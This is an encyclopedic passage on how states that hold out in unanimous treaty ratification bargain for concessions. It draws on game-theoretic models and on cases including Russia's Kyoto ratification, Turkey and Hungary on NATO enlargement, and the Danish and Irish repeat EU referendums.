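Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity removes external costs applies only to the costs of collective decisions. In the ten-state example, nine states suffer from pollution because no decision takes effect, and the veto that protects the tenth state does nothing for them. The political scientist Douglas Rae goes further in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), arguing that people cannot escape being vulnerable to the authority of others and that a universal right of consent is impossible. *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015), an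 essay on the discussion site Liberty Matters, points out that "unanimity" can also mean that any group whose members agree may go ahead by themselves. Buchanan and Tullock start from the stricter meaning, in which nobody may act for the whole body until all consent, and only that meaning gives a holdout bargaining power.

### What the tenth state can demand

In the ten-state example with one objector (b = 12), the objector ends with 2 if no treaty takes effect and 0 if all ten states ratify, so it refuses to ratify without side payments. Each of the other nine states ends with −2 without a treaty and 0 with one.

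Suppose the other nine states can pay the tenth to join. The tenth needs at least 2, and each of the others gains 2 from the treaty, so together they would pay up to 18. Any payment from 2 to 18 can leave every state at least as well off as it would be without the treaty, and the states have a total gain of 18 − 2 = 16 to divide.

| Situation | Tenth state ends with | Each of the other nine ends with |
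|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2 | −2 |
| All ten bargain with equal vetoes | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| The nine are committed and bargain as one bloc | 10 | −1.1 |
| The nine can proceed alone, and do | 11 | −1 |

If all ten states bargain with equal vetoes and split the gain equally, each gets 1.6 more than it would from breakdown, so the tenth state ends with 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. If the other nine have already committed themselves, they no longer have separate vetoes to bargain with. The bloc of nine and the holdout then split the gain equally, and the holdout ends with 2 + 8 = 10.

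If the nine can proceed alone, each of them gets −1 without the tenth state and 0 with it, so together they will pay it at most 9 to join. The tenth state would get 11 by staying out, so it won't join for less than that, and they make no deal. It has lost its bargaining power but is better off than before, because in this model the others cannot keep the benefits of their restraint to themselves. An agreement whose benefits go only to members, such as a trade bloc or an alliance, would leave the outsider much worse off.

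The figures 3.6 and 10 assume an equal split, which is a reasonable benchmark for bargainers who are equally patient and well informed, but governments need not follow it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that both sides would accept any point in the range rather than have no deal, and both know it, so logic alone does not determine the outcome. Without the equal split, the tenth state could end up with anything from 2 to 18. When the nine can proceed alone, the parties fail to agree however they would divide a gain, because 9 is less than 11.

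### A good alternative, and time to wait

A state that would do well without the treaty can demand more for joining it. For each extra unit that the tenth state would get from breakdown, its payoff from a deal rises by 0.9 when all ten bargain equally and by 0.5 when it faces a bloc. But each extra unit also reduces the gain left to share by one. If the tenth state would get more than 18 from breakdown, the others cannot offer it enough to join without ending up worse off than they would be without the treaty. A holdout that is bargaining for better terms therefore has reason to exaggerate somewhat how well it would do without the treaty, but not so much that the others conclude no deal is possible.

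Patience affects how the parties divide the gain. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, two sides take turns making proposals, and delay reduces an agreement's value to each. Suppose the nine lose 20% of the gain's value with every year of delay, and the tenth state loses 5%. If the bloc makes the first offer, it must give the tenth state about 79% of the 16, because otherwise the tenth state would do better to wait and make its own proposal. The tenth state then ends with 14.7 instead of 10.

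On long-term problems, the governments with the strongest reasons to want a treaty are also the best able to hold out for better terms, because they are the most patient. McLean and Stone note in *The Kyoto Protocol* that the governments most worried about climate change are those that care most about the distant future.

### Ratifying last

Ratifying in sequence solves the coordination problem in Kohnz's model, but if states can ask for payments, it also gives every state a reason to wait. If ten states all have a breakdown payoff of b = 8 and equal vetoes, they share a gain of 20 equally and no state pays another. If nine of them commit first and then bargain as a bloc, the tenth gets half the gain and receives a net payment of 8, although its interests are the same as theirs. Ratifying last is worth more to this state than a better breakdown payoff was to the state with b = 12, which received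 a net payment of 3.6 when all ten states had equal vetoes.

A state loses this bargaining power when it ratifies, as European Sources Online's *How EU can give Russia a nudge on Kyoto* pointed out while Russia was still deciding about the climate treaty. Maryland, the last of the thirteen American states to ratify the Articles of Confederation, used its position to press the others over their claims to western land. Early ratifiers can protect themselves by depositing their ratifications together or making them conditional on everyone else's, but they give up the chance to prompt others to follow.

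### Constraints at home

A negotiator can sometimes get a better deal by limiting what he is able to accept. Schelling illustrates this with a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller has reason to believe that $16,000 is his final offer. The seller might still persuade the third person to release the buyer from the bet, so the tactic works best when that person is hard to reach.

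A parliament can serve as the third person. Suppose the tenth state's parliament forbids ratification for less than 15 and will not meet again before the deadline. The other nine would still be 3 better off paying than letting the agreement fail. If parliament had set the figure at 19, no deal would be possible. Schelling gives a similar example from American diplomacy, in which the executive can hold firm because Congress has fixed the executive's position by law. A government can also create the constraint itself, through public statements that would make any concession humiliating. This is dangerous because both sides may commit to incompatible positions before either knows what the other has done.

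Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, developed the idea into a "two-level game", in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and with the groups at home whose approval they need. A leader's "win-set" is the set of agreements those groups would approve. A small win-set helps a negotiator get better terms but makes it less likely that the two sides' win-sets overlap. During the Panama Canal treaty talks, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned Panama that the text had to satisfy at least 67 senators. Putnam also distinguishes a leader who chooses to break a promise from one who cannot get it ratified, though other governments may struggle to tell the two apart.

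Domestic constraints affect whether states ratify. Spilker and Koubi studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries whose legislatures must approve treaties by a supermajority were less likely to ratify. The evidence that constraints win concessions is weaker. McLean and Stone tested this on the Kyoto Protocol, using each industrialised country's emission target as a measure of the terms it obtained. Countries that seemed likely to ratify slowly did not get easier targets, and countries with easier targets did not ratify sooner. This result comes from a single treaty, in which the European Union dominated the bargaining among the countries that joined, so it does not rule out the effect elsewhere.

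The United States faced a real constraint, but other governments did not believe it. Before the Kyoto conference, the Senate passed a resolution opposing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. According to McLean and Stone, European negotiators took this for a bargaining tactic and assumed President Clinton could somehow find the votes. Clinton never submitted the Protocol to the Senate. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) criticizes Schelling more broadly, arguing that his economic language and Cold War assumptions led him to misread the crises over Cuba and Vietnam that he used as illustrations.

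### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The United States accounted for 36.1% of the 1990 emissions that counted towards the Kyoto Protocol's 55% threshold. When President Bush rejected the Protocol in March 2001, only 63.9% remained, so any state or group with more than 8.9% could block it. Russia had 17.4%, enough to block it alone. Japan had 8.5% and would have needed a small partner. By 2004 the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for 44.2%, and only Russia or the United States could take the total past 55%.

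The American withdrawal made the other parties need Russia's ratification more, but it also made ratification less attractive to Russia. Russian emissions had fallen by about 30% during the 1990s, while its Kyoto target allowed it to return to the 1990 level, so it had a large surplus of emission rights to sell. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom 2007) reports estimates from 2001 that the surplus was worth between $4 billion and $35 billion a year. But the United States would have been the largest buyer, and European Sources Online judged that the surplus would probably have no major value in the short term.

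Russia won its first concession at the Marrakesh climate conference in November 2001. Countries could count carbon absorbed by their forests towards their targets, and Russia got its forest-management credit nearly doubled. McLean and Stone calculate that this raised its effective target to 105% of 1990 emissions. Using a statistical model that allows for factors such as population, emissions and a communist past, they estimate that Russia had about 368 million tonnes more room than comparable countries under the 1997 terms and 394 million after Marrakesh. The comparison covers only 35 countries, but it suggests that Russia obtained most of its advantage before it became pivotal.

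Russia had more to gain outside the treaty, because it wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union could block its entry. The EU wanted Russia to raise its domestic gas prices to world levels, arguing that cheap gas subsidised Russian industry. In April 2004 an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2004) described Kyoto as Russia's "big, valuable card" in these talks. It proposed a compromise in which Russia would raise gas prices by about 20% a year for five or six years, to roughly two and a half to three times their starting level. In May the two sides agreed on a smaller increase, which would roughly double industrial gas prices by 2010. President Putin promised on the same day to speed up ratification. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved the Protocol in October by 334 votes to 73, and it entered into force in February 2005.

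Observers disagree about how much the WTO deal mattered. McLean and Stone call it a "surprisingly frank quid pro quo" and conclude that the EU bought Russia's ratification. An anonymous analyst in Moscow told the environmental group Bellona that there had clearly been horse-trading, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* reports that Russia's economics ministry had wanted to use Kyoto this way. But the head of the EU's delegation in Moscow stressed that ratification served Russia's own ecological interests and could bring European investment in saving gas. Henry and Sundstrom give weight to both views. In their account, Putin delayed partly to settle conflicting advice about the costs and partly to win concessions on other subjects, but he also wanted Russia to look like a responsible member of the club of advanced countries.

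A deal over the timing of ratification fits the evidence better than one that changed Russia's decision. Most Russian economists who studied the question expected ratification to cost the country little or nothing. A Duma deputy told McLean and Stone that Putin had said privately that Russia would probably have to adopt the Protocol some time, but "neither soon, nor quickly". And if Russia ratified in return for WTO membership, it did so well before it joined in August 2012.

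Putin's party had a majority in the Duma, which passed government bills quickly, so parliament was not the obstacle. But two prominent critics, the climatologist Yuri Izrael and Putin's economic adviser Andrei Illarionov, created doubt. Izrael questioned whether human emissions caused much of the warming, and Illarionov claimed that the Protocol would stifle growth. Henry and Sundstrom think Putin let them keep talking because the uncertainty helped him bargain.

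### Turkey, Hungary and NATO enlargement

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. All thirty allies had to accept them, and Turkey objected at once. It accused the two countries, Sweden in particular, of sheltering members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which has fought the Turkish state since the 1980s, and followers of Fethullah Gülen, the cleric it blamed for a coup attempt in 2016. It also wanted them to extradite suspects and lift restrictions on arms exports.

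On 28 June 2022 Turkey, Finland and Sweden signed a memorandum in Madrid. Finland and Sweden promised to deny support to a Kurdish militia in Syria and to Gülen's movement, to handle extradition requests quickly and to maintain no arms embargo against Turkey. NATO then invited both countries to join, but Turkey still had to ratify their accession. By the end of September, 28 allies had ratified it, leaving only Turkey and Hungary.

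Sweden allowed arms exports again, amended its constitution to make it easier to restrict terrorist groups, and criminalized participation in such groups from June 2023. But it could not deliver every extradition. In December 2022 its Supreme Court blocked the extradition of Bülent Keneş, a journalist whom President Erdoğan had named in public. The ruling constrained the Swedish government in the way Schelling described, and Turkey eventually ratified without getting Keneş.

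Turkey then separated the two applications. Its parliament approved Finland's on 30 March 2023, three days after Hungary's parliament did, and Finland joined on 4 April. In July, Erdoğan agreed to send Sweden's application to parliament. Sweden promised to support Turkey's efforts to join the European Union, and NATO created a post of special coordinator for counter-terrorism. Turkey's parliament still did not approve Sweden's application until 23 January 2024. Three days after the vote, the US government notified Congress that it planned to sell Turkey F-16 fighters and upgrades worth up to $23 billion. Turkey had first asked for the aircraft in October 2021, seven months before Sweden applied.

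Hungary never published a list of demands. Its government said it supported Sweden's membership but that members of parliament resented Swedish criticism of Hungarian democracy, and the governing party repeatedly put off the vote. On 23 February 2024 the Swedish prime minister visited Budapest and agreed to sell Hungary four Gripen fighters, in addition to the fourteen it leased. Parliament approved Sweden's membership on 26 February by 188 votes to 6, and Sweden joined on 7 March. Hungary gained much less than Turkey, because it got only the visit and aircraft that it was paying for.

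Turkey and Hungary could wait because they already had NATO's protection, while delay left Sweden exposed. The other members could not admit Sweden without them. As in Russia, the leaders had reliable majorities in parliament, so Hungary was not very convincing when it cited its legislators' feelings. Hungary's experience suggests, though, that the last state to ratify does not always do best. After Turkey ratified, Hungary alone held up the enlargement, and within five weeks it settled for little. It may have wanted little, or it may have found that the last holdout also faces all the pressure.

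### What limits leverage

A state is in a poor position to hold out when it needs something else from the other parties. Putnam's theory implies that Poland's contentious parliament and coal-reliant economy should have helped it bargain. But Poland wanted to join the European Union, which required applicants to ratify the environmental treaties to which the EU was a party. Poland ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002, and the European Commission later made it cut its planned emission allowances by 16.5%. McLean and Stone find that EU applicants accepted tighter targets than otherwise similar countries. Comparing Poland with Russia doesn't cleanly test the effect of wanting EU membership, though, because Poland's share of emissions was far too small to block the Protocol.

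When a holdout links its ratification to another subject, the other states can retaliate by doing the same. In February 2023, 29 US senators wrote that Congress could not consider selling F-16s to Turkey until it had ratified Finland's and Sweden's applications to join NATO. To Turkey the aircraft were a reward for ratifying, but the senators were withholding something it had wanted all along. Schelling suggests defending against such linkage by sending negotiators with authority to discuss only the matter at hand. That also rules out side payments on other subjects, which were a large part of what settled both the Kyoto and NATO cases.

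A holdout's success also encourages other states to hold out. If one of the nine willing states in the example delays too, the remaining eight face two holdouts. An equal split of the 16 among three parties gives the state with b = 12 a final payoff of 7.3 instead of 10, and the new holdout ends with 3.3. If every state holds out, all ten are bargaining with equal vetoes again, and the original holdout's payoff returns to 3.6. It does even worse if there are two holdouts and they commit to incompatible demands. Eight states that gain 2 each will pay no more than 16 in total, so the treaty fails if both holdouts insist on 10.

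If other states might copy a holdout's demand, its partners have a reason to refuse even a modest one. Schelling notes that bargainers often say that if they did it for one they would have to do it for everyone. The excuse works only if the concession would become public, so secrecy can make a deal easier. At Marrakesh the concessions were public, and Russia was not the only country to ask for more. According to McLean and Stone, the average target rose from 96.6% of 1990 emissions under the original Protocol to an effective 101% after the conference.

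## How holdouts are accommodated

Russia and Turkey ratified after winning benefits that lay mostly outside the treaties themselves. A holdout's partners can also meet its objections to the treaty itself, but this is harder once some states have ratified. Changing the text then usually means that all of those states must ratify again, so governments look for concessions that don't change the text.

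### Forms of accommodation

The table starts with the forms that change the agreement least.

| Form | What it changes | What the holdout gains | What the others lose | Do earlier ratifiers have to ratify again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side payment | Nothing in the agreement | Money, or a concession on another subject | The price, and perhaps similar demands from others | No |
| Interpretive declaration | Nothing; states record how they read the text | Reassurance, and an answer to critics at home | Very little | No |
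| Legal guarantee | Nothing, but the reading binds the states that gave it | Protection against a different reading later | The freedom to argue for that reading | No, unless they later write it into a treaty |
| Delayed duty | When a duty begins for the holdout | Time | The holdout's contribution in the meantime | Only if the text does not already allow it |
| Opt-out | Which duties bind the holdout | Exemption from part of the agreement | The holdout's contribution in that field | Only if the text does not already allow it |
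| Renegotiated text | The terms for everyone | Whatever it can negotiate | Terms they had already approved, and time | Yes |

Delays and opt-outs are easy to grant before signature. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, and the Maastricht Treaty let Britain stay out of the common social policy. The other states ratified these exceptions with the rest of the treaty. If a state asks for the same thing after signature, its partners must either amend the text or find wording that doesn't count as an amendment. Late concessions therefore tend to be either substantial or quick, but not both, unless the treaty already leaves the point open, for instance by letting a state opt out of a provision by giving notice.

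The European Union is the best example of this, because every member must ratify a treaty that amends the existing ones. EU law also rules out two options that other treaties allow. De Búrca (2011) explains in *If at First You Don't Succeed* that members cannot apply an amending treaty provisionally while they wait for the last ratification, and that a reservation by a single member would go against the idea of a common legal order. EU leaders have instead agreed collectively on declarations and decisions for the state that is struggling to ratify.

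*The puzzle of double referendums in the European Union* (Atikcan, 2015) lists five referendums up to 2009 in which voters rejected an amending treaty. Three of them were in Denmark and Ireland, and each time the country held a second referendum that reversed the result.

| Treaty and country | First vote | Turnout | Second vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, Denmark | 2 June 1992: 50.7% No | 83.1% | 18 May 1993: 56.7% Yes | 86.5% |
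| Nice, Ireland | 7 June 2001: 53.9% No | 34.8% | 19 October 2002: 62.9% Yes | 49.5% |
| Lisbon, Ireland | 12 June 2008: 53.4% No | 53.1% | 2 October 2009: 67.1% Yes | 59% |

### Denmark and the Maastricht Treaty

The Maastricht Treaty created the European Union and set out the path to a single currency. After the Danish No, seven parties in the Danish parliament drew up a list of concerns. The heads of government of all twelve members answered it in Edinburgh in December 1992, in a text available as the European Council's *Decision of the Heads of State and Government* (1994). (The European Council is the body in which the members' leaders meet.) It dealt with four subjects:

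- **Currency.** Denmark would not join the single currency and would keep its own monetary policy. A protocol to the Maastricht Treaty had already given it the right to stay out, so it only had to give notice.
- **Defence.** Denmark would take no part in EU decisions and actions with defence implications. It would give up the Union's rotating presidency whenever they came up, and would not stop other members from cooperating more closely.
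- **Citizenship.** EU citizenship would not replace national citizenship, and national law alone would decide who was Danish. This restated what the treaty already provided.
- **Justice and home affairs.** Denmark would participate fully. It added a declaration that any later transfer of sovereignty in this field would need either five-sixths of its parliament or a parliamentary majority plus a referendum.

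Danish politicians presented these terms as four opt-outs, but only those on currency and defence excused Denmark from anything at the time. The justice opt-out gained practical effect later, under the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. The other eleven members lost little, because the terms applied only to Denmark, which could give up any of them at any time. It gave up the defence opt-out in 2022, after a referendum held a few months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

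The decision's legal effect was unclear. The British prime minister, John Major, who chaired the summit, told reporters that it was legally binding but required neither a change in the treaty nor "a fresh round of ratification" (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Joint Doorstep Interview with M Jacques Delors*, 1992). His government told Parliament that the decision bound all the parties to the Maastricht Treaty (Hansard, 1992), and Major later confirmed that it did so even though nobody had signed it (Hansard, 1993). The German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, called it purely declaratory. *The Treaty of Lisbon after the Second Irish Referendum*, a briefing for British members of parliament (Miller, 2009), also quotes the Labour MP Nigel Spearing, who asked how a decision that left the treaty unchanged could have a different effect. The ambiguity suited the Danish government, which needed to show its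 voters that something had changed, as well as the other governments, which needed to show their parliaments that nothing had changed.

Survey figures that Atikcan collects suggest that the decision won over enough voters to change the result. About 24% of those who had voted No in 1992 thought the second referendum raised a new issue, and 40% of this group switched to Yes. That is nearly 10% of the No voters, or about 4.9% of everyone who voted. If the rest had voted as before, these switchers would have lifted the Yes share from 49.3% to about 54%. Some of them might have switched anyway, because the Socialist People's Party had also switched to campaigning for a Yes.

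Danish voters also heard a threat. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, foreign minister at the time of the first vote, told Atikcan he had argued in 1993 that a second No would mean leaving the Community. Half of the No voters in 1992 said they would have voted Yes if they had expected a rupture. The share of voters who feared exclusion rose from 14% in 1992 to 21% in 1993. Denmark's partners and its own government improved the offer and also made rejection look worse, so the result cannot show what the offer would have achieved alone.

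### Ireland, Nice and Lisbon

Ireland votes on EU treaties because its Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that significant changes to them require a constitutional amendment, which voters must approve. The Treaty of Nice prepared the EU's institutions for the entry of countries from central and eastern Europe. After Irish voters rejected it, the government obtained only two declarations, adopted in Seville in June 2002. In one, Ireland stated that the treaty did not affect its military neutrality, and in the other, the European Council agreed. The government's second proposal to voters also added a clause to the constitution that barred Ireland from joining an EU common defence without another referendum.

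The vote counts in Miller's briefing are a reason to doubt that the declarations achieved much. Between the two referendums, Yes votes doubled from 453,461 to 906,317, while No votes rose slightly from 528,478 to 534,887. Some No voters switched, but new No voters replaced them. The government won mainly because people who had stayed at home in 2001 turned out to vote Yes, after a much more energetic campaign.

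The Lisbon Treaty, which reorganised the EU's institutions and voting rules, was harder to rescue. Research for the Irish government found that 70% of the population still favoured EU membership. People who had voted No or abstained said they knew too little about the treaty, or were worried about corporate tax, neutrality, abortion and the loss of Ireland's member of the European Commission (the EU's executive). In August 2008 Irish officials travelled to Copenhagen to learn how Denmark had managed its second vote.

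In December the EU's leaders offered Ireland legal guarantees on its concerns if it committed to seeking ratification before the Commission's term ended, according to The Irish Times' *Draft Conclusions*. The leaders settled the wording the following June in the European Council's *Ireland and the Treaty of Lisbon* (2009). They guaranteed that nothing in the treaty changed the EU's powers over taxation, affected the Irish constitution's provisions on the right to life, the family and education, or prejudiced Ireland's neutrality. The treaty would not create a European army or introduce conscription. A separate declaration on workers' rights and public services was not binding. The leaders also promised to turn the guarantees into a protocol when the next country joined the EU, which would "clarify but not change" the treaty.

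The promise about the Commission meant that the other members gave up a reform they had all accepted. Under the Lisbon Treaty, only two-thirds of the member states would have had a commissioner at any one time from 2014, but the European Council could unanimously set a different number. The leaders promised to use this power so that every country kept its commissioner, and no state had to ratify anything again. Richard Corbett, a British member of the European Parliament, called this concession a "major coup" for Ireland. If the Irish had voted No again, the EU would have stayed under the Treaty of Nice, which also required a smaller Commission. Miller cites reports that the Czech government, then chairing the EU's meetings, had a plan to apply that requirement. Voters who wanted Ireland to keep its commissioner therefore had a better chance if they voted Yes.

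Ireland's partners kept both promises. The Commission still has one member from each state, and the protocol entered into force in December 2014.

A quarter of those who had voted No in 2008 switched to Yes in 2009. In a survey cited by Atikcan, 87% of voters believed the guarantees would let Ireland keep its commissioner, 82% believed they left Ireland in control of its abortion laws, and 77% believed the same about taxes. People who knew about the guarantees on the commissioner and on tax were more likely to vote Yes, even after researchers allowed for party loyalty and general attitudes to the EU. But Ireland's economy had collapsed between the votes, and the belief that a Yes would ease the crisis was one of the two strongest predictors of a Yes vote. Atikcan's own evidence comes from interviews with 38 Danish and Irish campaigners. Several, from both the Yes and No camps, said the guarantees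 had disarmed the No side. The interviews took place years later, and Atikcan warns that it is hard to prove what made voters switch without surveys that follow the same people through both campaigns.

### The Czech president's signature

After the Irish vote, the treaty still needed ratification by Poland and the Czech Republic. Poland's president signed it eight days later. Both houses of the Czech parliament had approved it by May 2009, but President Václav Klaus, who opposed it, still had to sign. He had said in June that he would not rush, since Ireland, Poland and Germany had not finished ratifying either. He also argued that Ireland's concessions changed the treaty and that the Czech parliament should ratify them.

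A week after the Irish vote, Klaus made a new demand, that the Czech Republic be added to Protocol 30, which set out how the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applied to Britain and Poland. He said the Charter might otherwise allow the families of Germans expelled from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War to reclaim property. At the end of October the other leaders promised to extend the protocol to the Czech Republic at the time of the next accession treaty. The Czech constitutional court dismissed a challenge to the Lisbon Treaty on 3 November, and Klaus signed the same day. The treaty entered into force on 1 December 2009.

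The other states began to carry out the promise. In October 2011, member governments forwarded the Czech proposal for a protocol to the European Council, which decided to consult the European Parliament and the Commission (Council of the EU (2013)). The European Parliament (2013) objected that Protocol 30 was "not an 'opt-out'". In its view, the protocol left Britain and Poland bound by the Charter and only created legal uncertainty. Its resolution on the Czech proposal passed by 574 votes to 82, with 24 abstentions, according to the legislative tracking site Parltrack. A new Czech government under Bohuslav Sobotka then decided that the country no longer needed the exemption, as Radio Prague's *Czechs to drop EU Charter of Fundamental Rights exemption* reported. At the government's request, officials recommended ending the procedure in April 2014 (Council of the EU (2014)).

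Klaus had the strongest position a holdout can have, because every other state had ratified. He gave a signature he could not take back in return for the promise of a future protocol. His partners did not break the promise, but it lasted only as long as the Czech government wanted it, and the Czech Republic never got the protocol. If Parliament's lawyers were right, the protocol would not have changed anything.

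### Why France and the Netherlands did not vote again

The Lisbon Treaty itself began as an accommodation. In 2004 the EU's members signed a Treaty establishing a Constitution for Europe. French voters rejected it on 29 May 2005, by about 55% to 45%, and Dutch voters did so three days later, by about 62% to 38%. Neither country held a second referendum, and the EU abandoned the text, although Spanish voters had already approved it.

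One explanation is size. A Danish politician told Atikcan that a No vote in a small country is that country's problem, while a No vote in a big country is the EU's. Brendan Halligan, who coordinated an Irish Yes campaign, said that Denmark or Ireland could leave the EU without much trouble, but that there would be no EU without France. Half of the method that worked in Denmark was a warning that a second No would lead to the country's departure. If Halligan was right, nobody could have believed the same warning about France.

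Size explains the Dutch case less well, since the Netherlands had only about 16 million people. But two rejections in one week made it pointless to repeat the vote in one country alone, and the British government quickly suspended its own planned referendum, which it was likely to lose. De Búrca writes that people took the double No as the death of the treaty. The objections were also harder to answer with a guarantee, which suits a worry specific to one country, such as Irish neutrality. Many French and Dutch voters disliked the general direction of the EU or their own governments. All these causes made a repeat vote less likely, so it is impossible to tell from two votes which of them was decisive.

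The governments therefore renegotiated the text, which is the most burdensome form of accommodation. They dropped the word "constitution", the flag and the anthem, removed "free and undistorted competition" from the EU's listed objectives at France's request, and gave national parliaments a somewhat stronger role, which the Dutch had wanted. Most of the institutional reforms stayed, and de Búrca calls the result substantially similar to the rejected treaty. Every member had to ratify the new treaty, including those that had ratified the earlier version, and the reforms took effect about three years later than planned. France and the Netherlands ratified it in parliament, so the voters whose rejection had led to the renegotiation did not vote on the new treaty.

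### Ukraine and Canada

The EU's agreements with outside countries also often need ratification by every member, but governments can apply large parts of them provisionally. Those parts can then take effect even if one member delays ratification.

In April 2016 Dutch voters rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine, a treaty on trade and political cooperation, by 61% to 38% on a turnout of 32%. The vote was advisory, but the Dutch government did not want to ignore it. Every other member state had ratified the agreement, and its trade provisions had applied provisionally since January. In December the 28 leaders adopted a decision like the one for Denmark. It stated that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for EU membership, oblige members to defend it, give Ukrainians the right to live and work in the EU, or require extra money from member states. The Dutch parliament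 then approved the agreement without a second referendum, and it entered into force in September 2017. According to SWP's *It Is Up to the Government*, the EU is usually at least prepared to clarify matters after a No to a treaty change or an association agreement. The decision did not bind later EU policy, and Ukraine became a candidate in June 2022 with the Netherlands' agreement.

In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, blocked the signing of the EU's Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement with Canada (CETA). Belgium's federal government could not sign without the consent of its regions. Wallonia objected mainly to a special court in which foreign investors could sue governments. After two weeks of talks, the Belgian governments agreed on terms. The EU and Canada adopted a joint interpretation of the agreement, and Belgium promised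 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the investor court was lawful. Wallonia and other regional authorities declared that they did not intend to ratify the investor court in its existing form. The parties signed CETA on 30 October without changing its text.

These concessions persuaded Belgium to sign but did not settle whether it would ratify. The Court of Justice approved the investor court in 2019. Agence Europe reported that several states had been waiting for this ruling, but Belgium has still not ratified.

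CETA has applied provisionally since 21 September 2017, which removed 98% of the tariffs between Canada and the EU, according to Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*. HillNotes' *Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2025) explains that the parts that do not apply include investment protection, the investor court, and a few terms on financial services and intellectual property. The European Commission counted 17 ratifications in July 2026, the same number as in August 2025, when HillNotes listed the ten states that had not ratified as Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Poland and Slovenia.

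Hurrelmann (2023) thinks CETA may never fully enter into force because several of the countries that have not ratified it have divided governments or governments without clear majorities. Provisional application also gives both sides less reason to settle. Supporters already have nearly all the trade benefits, so they will not concede much to secure the remaining ratifications, and opponents have kept the investor court from operating. Eunews reports complaints that partial application holds back investment in raw materials, but this is a modest drawback compared with losing the agreement.

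A holdout could still end CETA's provisional application. When the agreement was signed, the EU's governments stated that this would happen if a member's ratification failed permanently and its government formally gave notice of the failure. Cyprus's parliament voted against CETA in 2020, but its government has never given notice. The agreement can therefore continue after a parliament rejects it, as long as that country's government does not give notice.

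### Consent and repeat votes

Second referendums have drawn criticism. Joe Higgins, an Irish socialist politician, complained to Atikcan that voters had to keep voting until they gave the establishment the result it wanted. De Búrca, who says she is explaining the practice and not defending it, finds it "unsatisfactory and unsustainable" because the declarations cannot amend the treaty that voters rejected, and because leaders sidestep the result of a legitimate procedure.

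On the other view, consent requires accommodation when one country's decision binds all the others. Corbett asked why 26 countries should suffer because one had said No, and thought it reasonable to ask that country what had gone wrong. Bertoncini (2017), in *National referendums on European issues*, writes that about half of the No votes on European questions were fully respected, and that trouble arises over "indivisible" questions, on which one country's democratic decision conflicts with those of the others. Norway twice voted against joining the EU, and Denmark and Sweden voted to stay out of the euro. The other countries could carry on without them, so did not press for new votes. Schimmelfennig, who compared all 15 negative referendums on European integration since 1972, likewise suggests that governments' responses depend on how damaging failure would be and for whom.

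A second vote leaves the veto in place, since the Danes and the Irish could have refused again. Turnout was higher in each repeat vote. In the first Nice referendum, No voters made up only about 18% of the Irish electorate, a weak basis for stopping a treaty that fourteen other countries wanted. People also change their minds for good reasons. The Loop's *Voting once or voting twice?* argues that Danish and Irish voters were willing to reconsider when their governments made a better case, and notes that Norwegians used their second vote, 20 years after the first, to confirm their No.

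But governments held second votes only after a No. The conditions in Ireland also became less favourable to the No side. Before the second vote on Nice, the government stopped the official Referendum Commission from presenting the arguments for and against the treaty, and between the two votes on Lisbon it closed a public forum that had held debates around the country. The warnings about membership are even more troubling, because the EU's treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member, and if a treaty fails, the old ones remain in force for everyone. The protection that Buchanan and Tullock saw in a veto is much weaker if voters believe that using it will end their country's membership.

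A repeat referendum is easiest to reconcile with voters' consent when the second question really differs from the first. By that standard, Denmark's second vote on Maastricht is the easiest to defend, since Denmark opted out of the defence policy and gave formal notice that it would keep its currency. Ireland's second vote on Lisbon followed a real change to the plans for the future Commission. The declarations on Nice offered the least, although the new clause in the Irish constitution gave voters something new. Holding a repeat vote, despite its faults, still respects voters more than ratifying a treaty in parliament that is very similar to one they rejected, as the French and Dutch governments did.

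### Whether concessions encourage later holdouts

If states see that refusing wins better terms, more of them should refuse. There is some direct evidence that people drew this lesson. In 2008 Irish opponents of the Lisbon Treaty campaigned with the slogan "Ireland Can Do Better" and told voters that a No vote would bring a better deal, as it had after Nice. Atikcan sees this as a new kind of bargaining power for small states. Once the government came back with guarantees, however, the campaigners could no longer say that a better deal was available, and one said that the guarantees had taken "the negotiating table away". Klaus made his demand after watching Ireland get its guarantees, and he asked for terms that Britain and Poland already had.

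The timing of other votes is hard to explain simply by encouragement from earlier holdouts. Danish and Irish voters both approved the next treaty, the Amsterdam Treaty, at the first attempt in 1998, even though Denmark's success in 1992 should have tempted them to reject it. The next rejection, by Irish voters, came nine years after Denmark's, and the reason No voters gave most often, cited by 39%, was a lack of information. The promise to Klaus did not bring a rush of further demands either, although that was partly because no ratifications were left to withhold.

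Campaigners and officials clearly learned from earlier cases, but nobody can say how many voters or governments refused because of those cases. The EU has ratified only a handful of amending treaties since 1992, and opposition to integration was growing over the same period for other reasons. The concessions were also so small that they may not have tempted many governments. There have been few chances to observe new holdouts since the Lisbon Treaty. The Carnegie Endowment reports that governments, fearing referendums, have avoided treaty change and relied on ordinary legislation or creative readings of the existing treaties. When Britain blocked a treaty change on budget discipline in 2011, most other member states signed a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact.

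## Refusals that no concession has settled: the nuclear test ban

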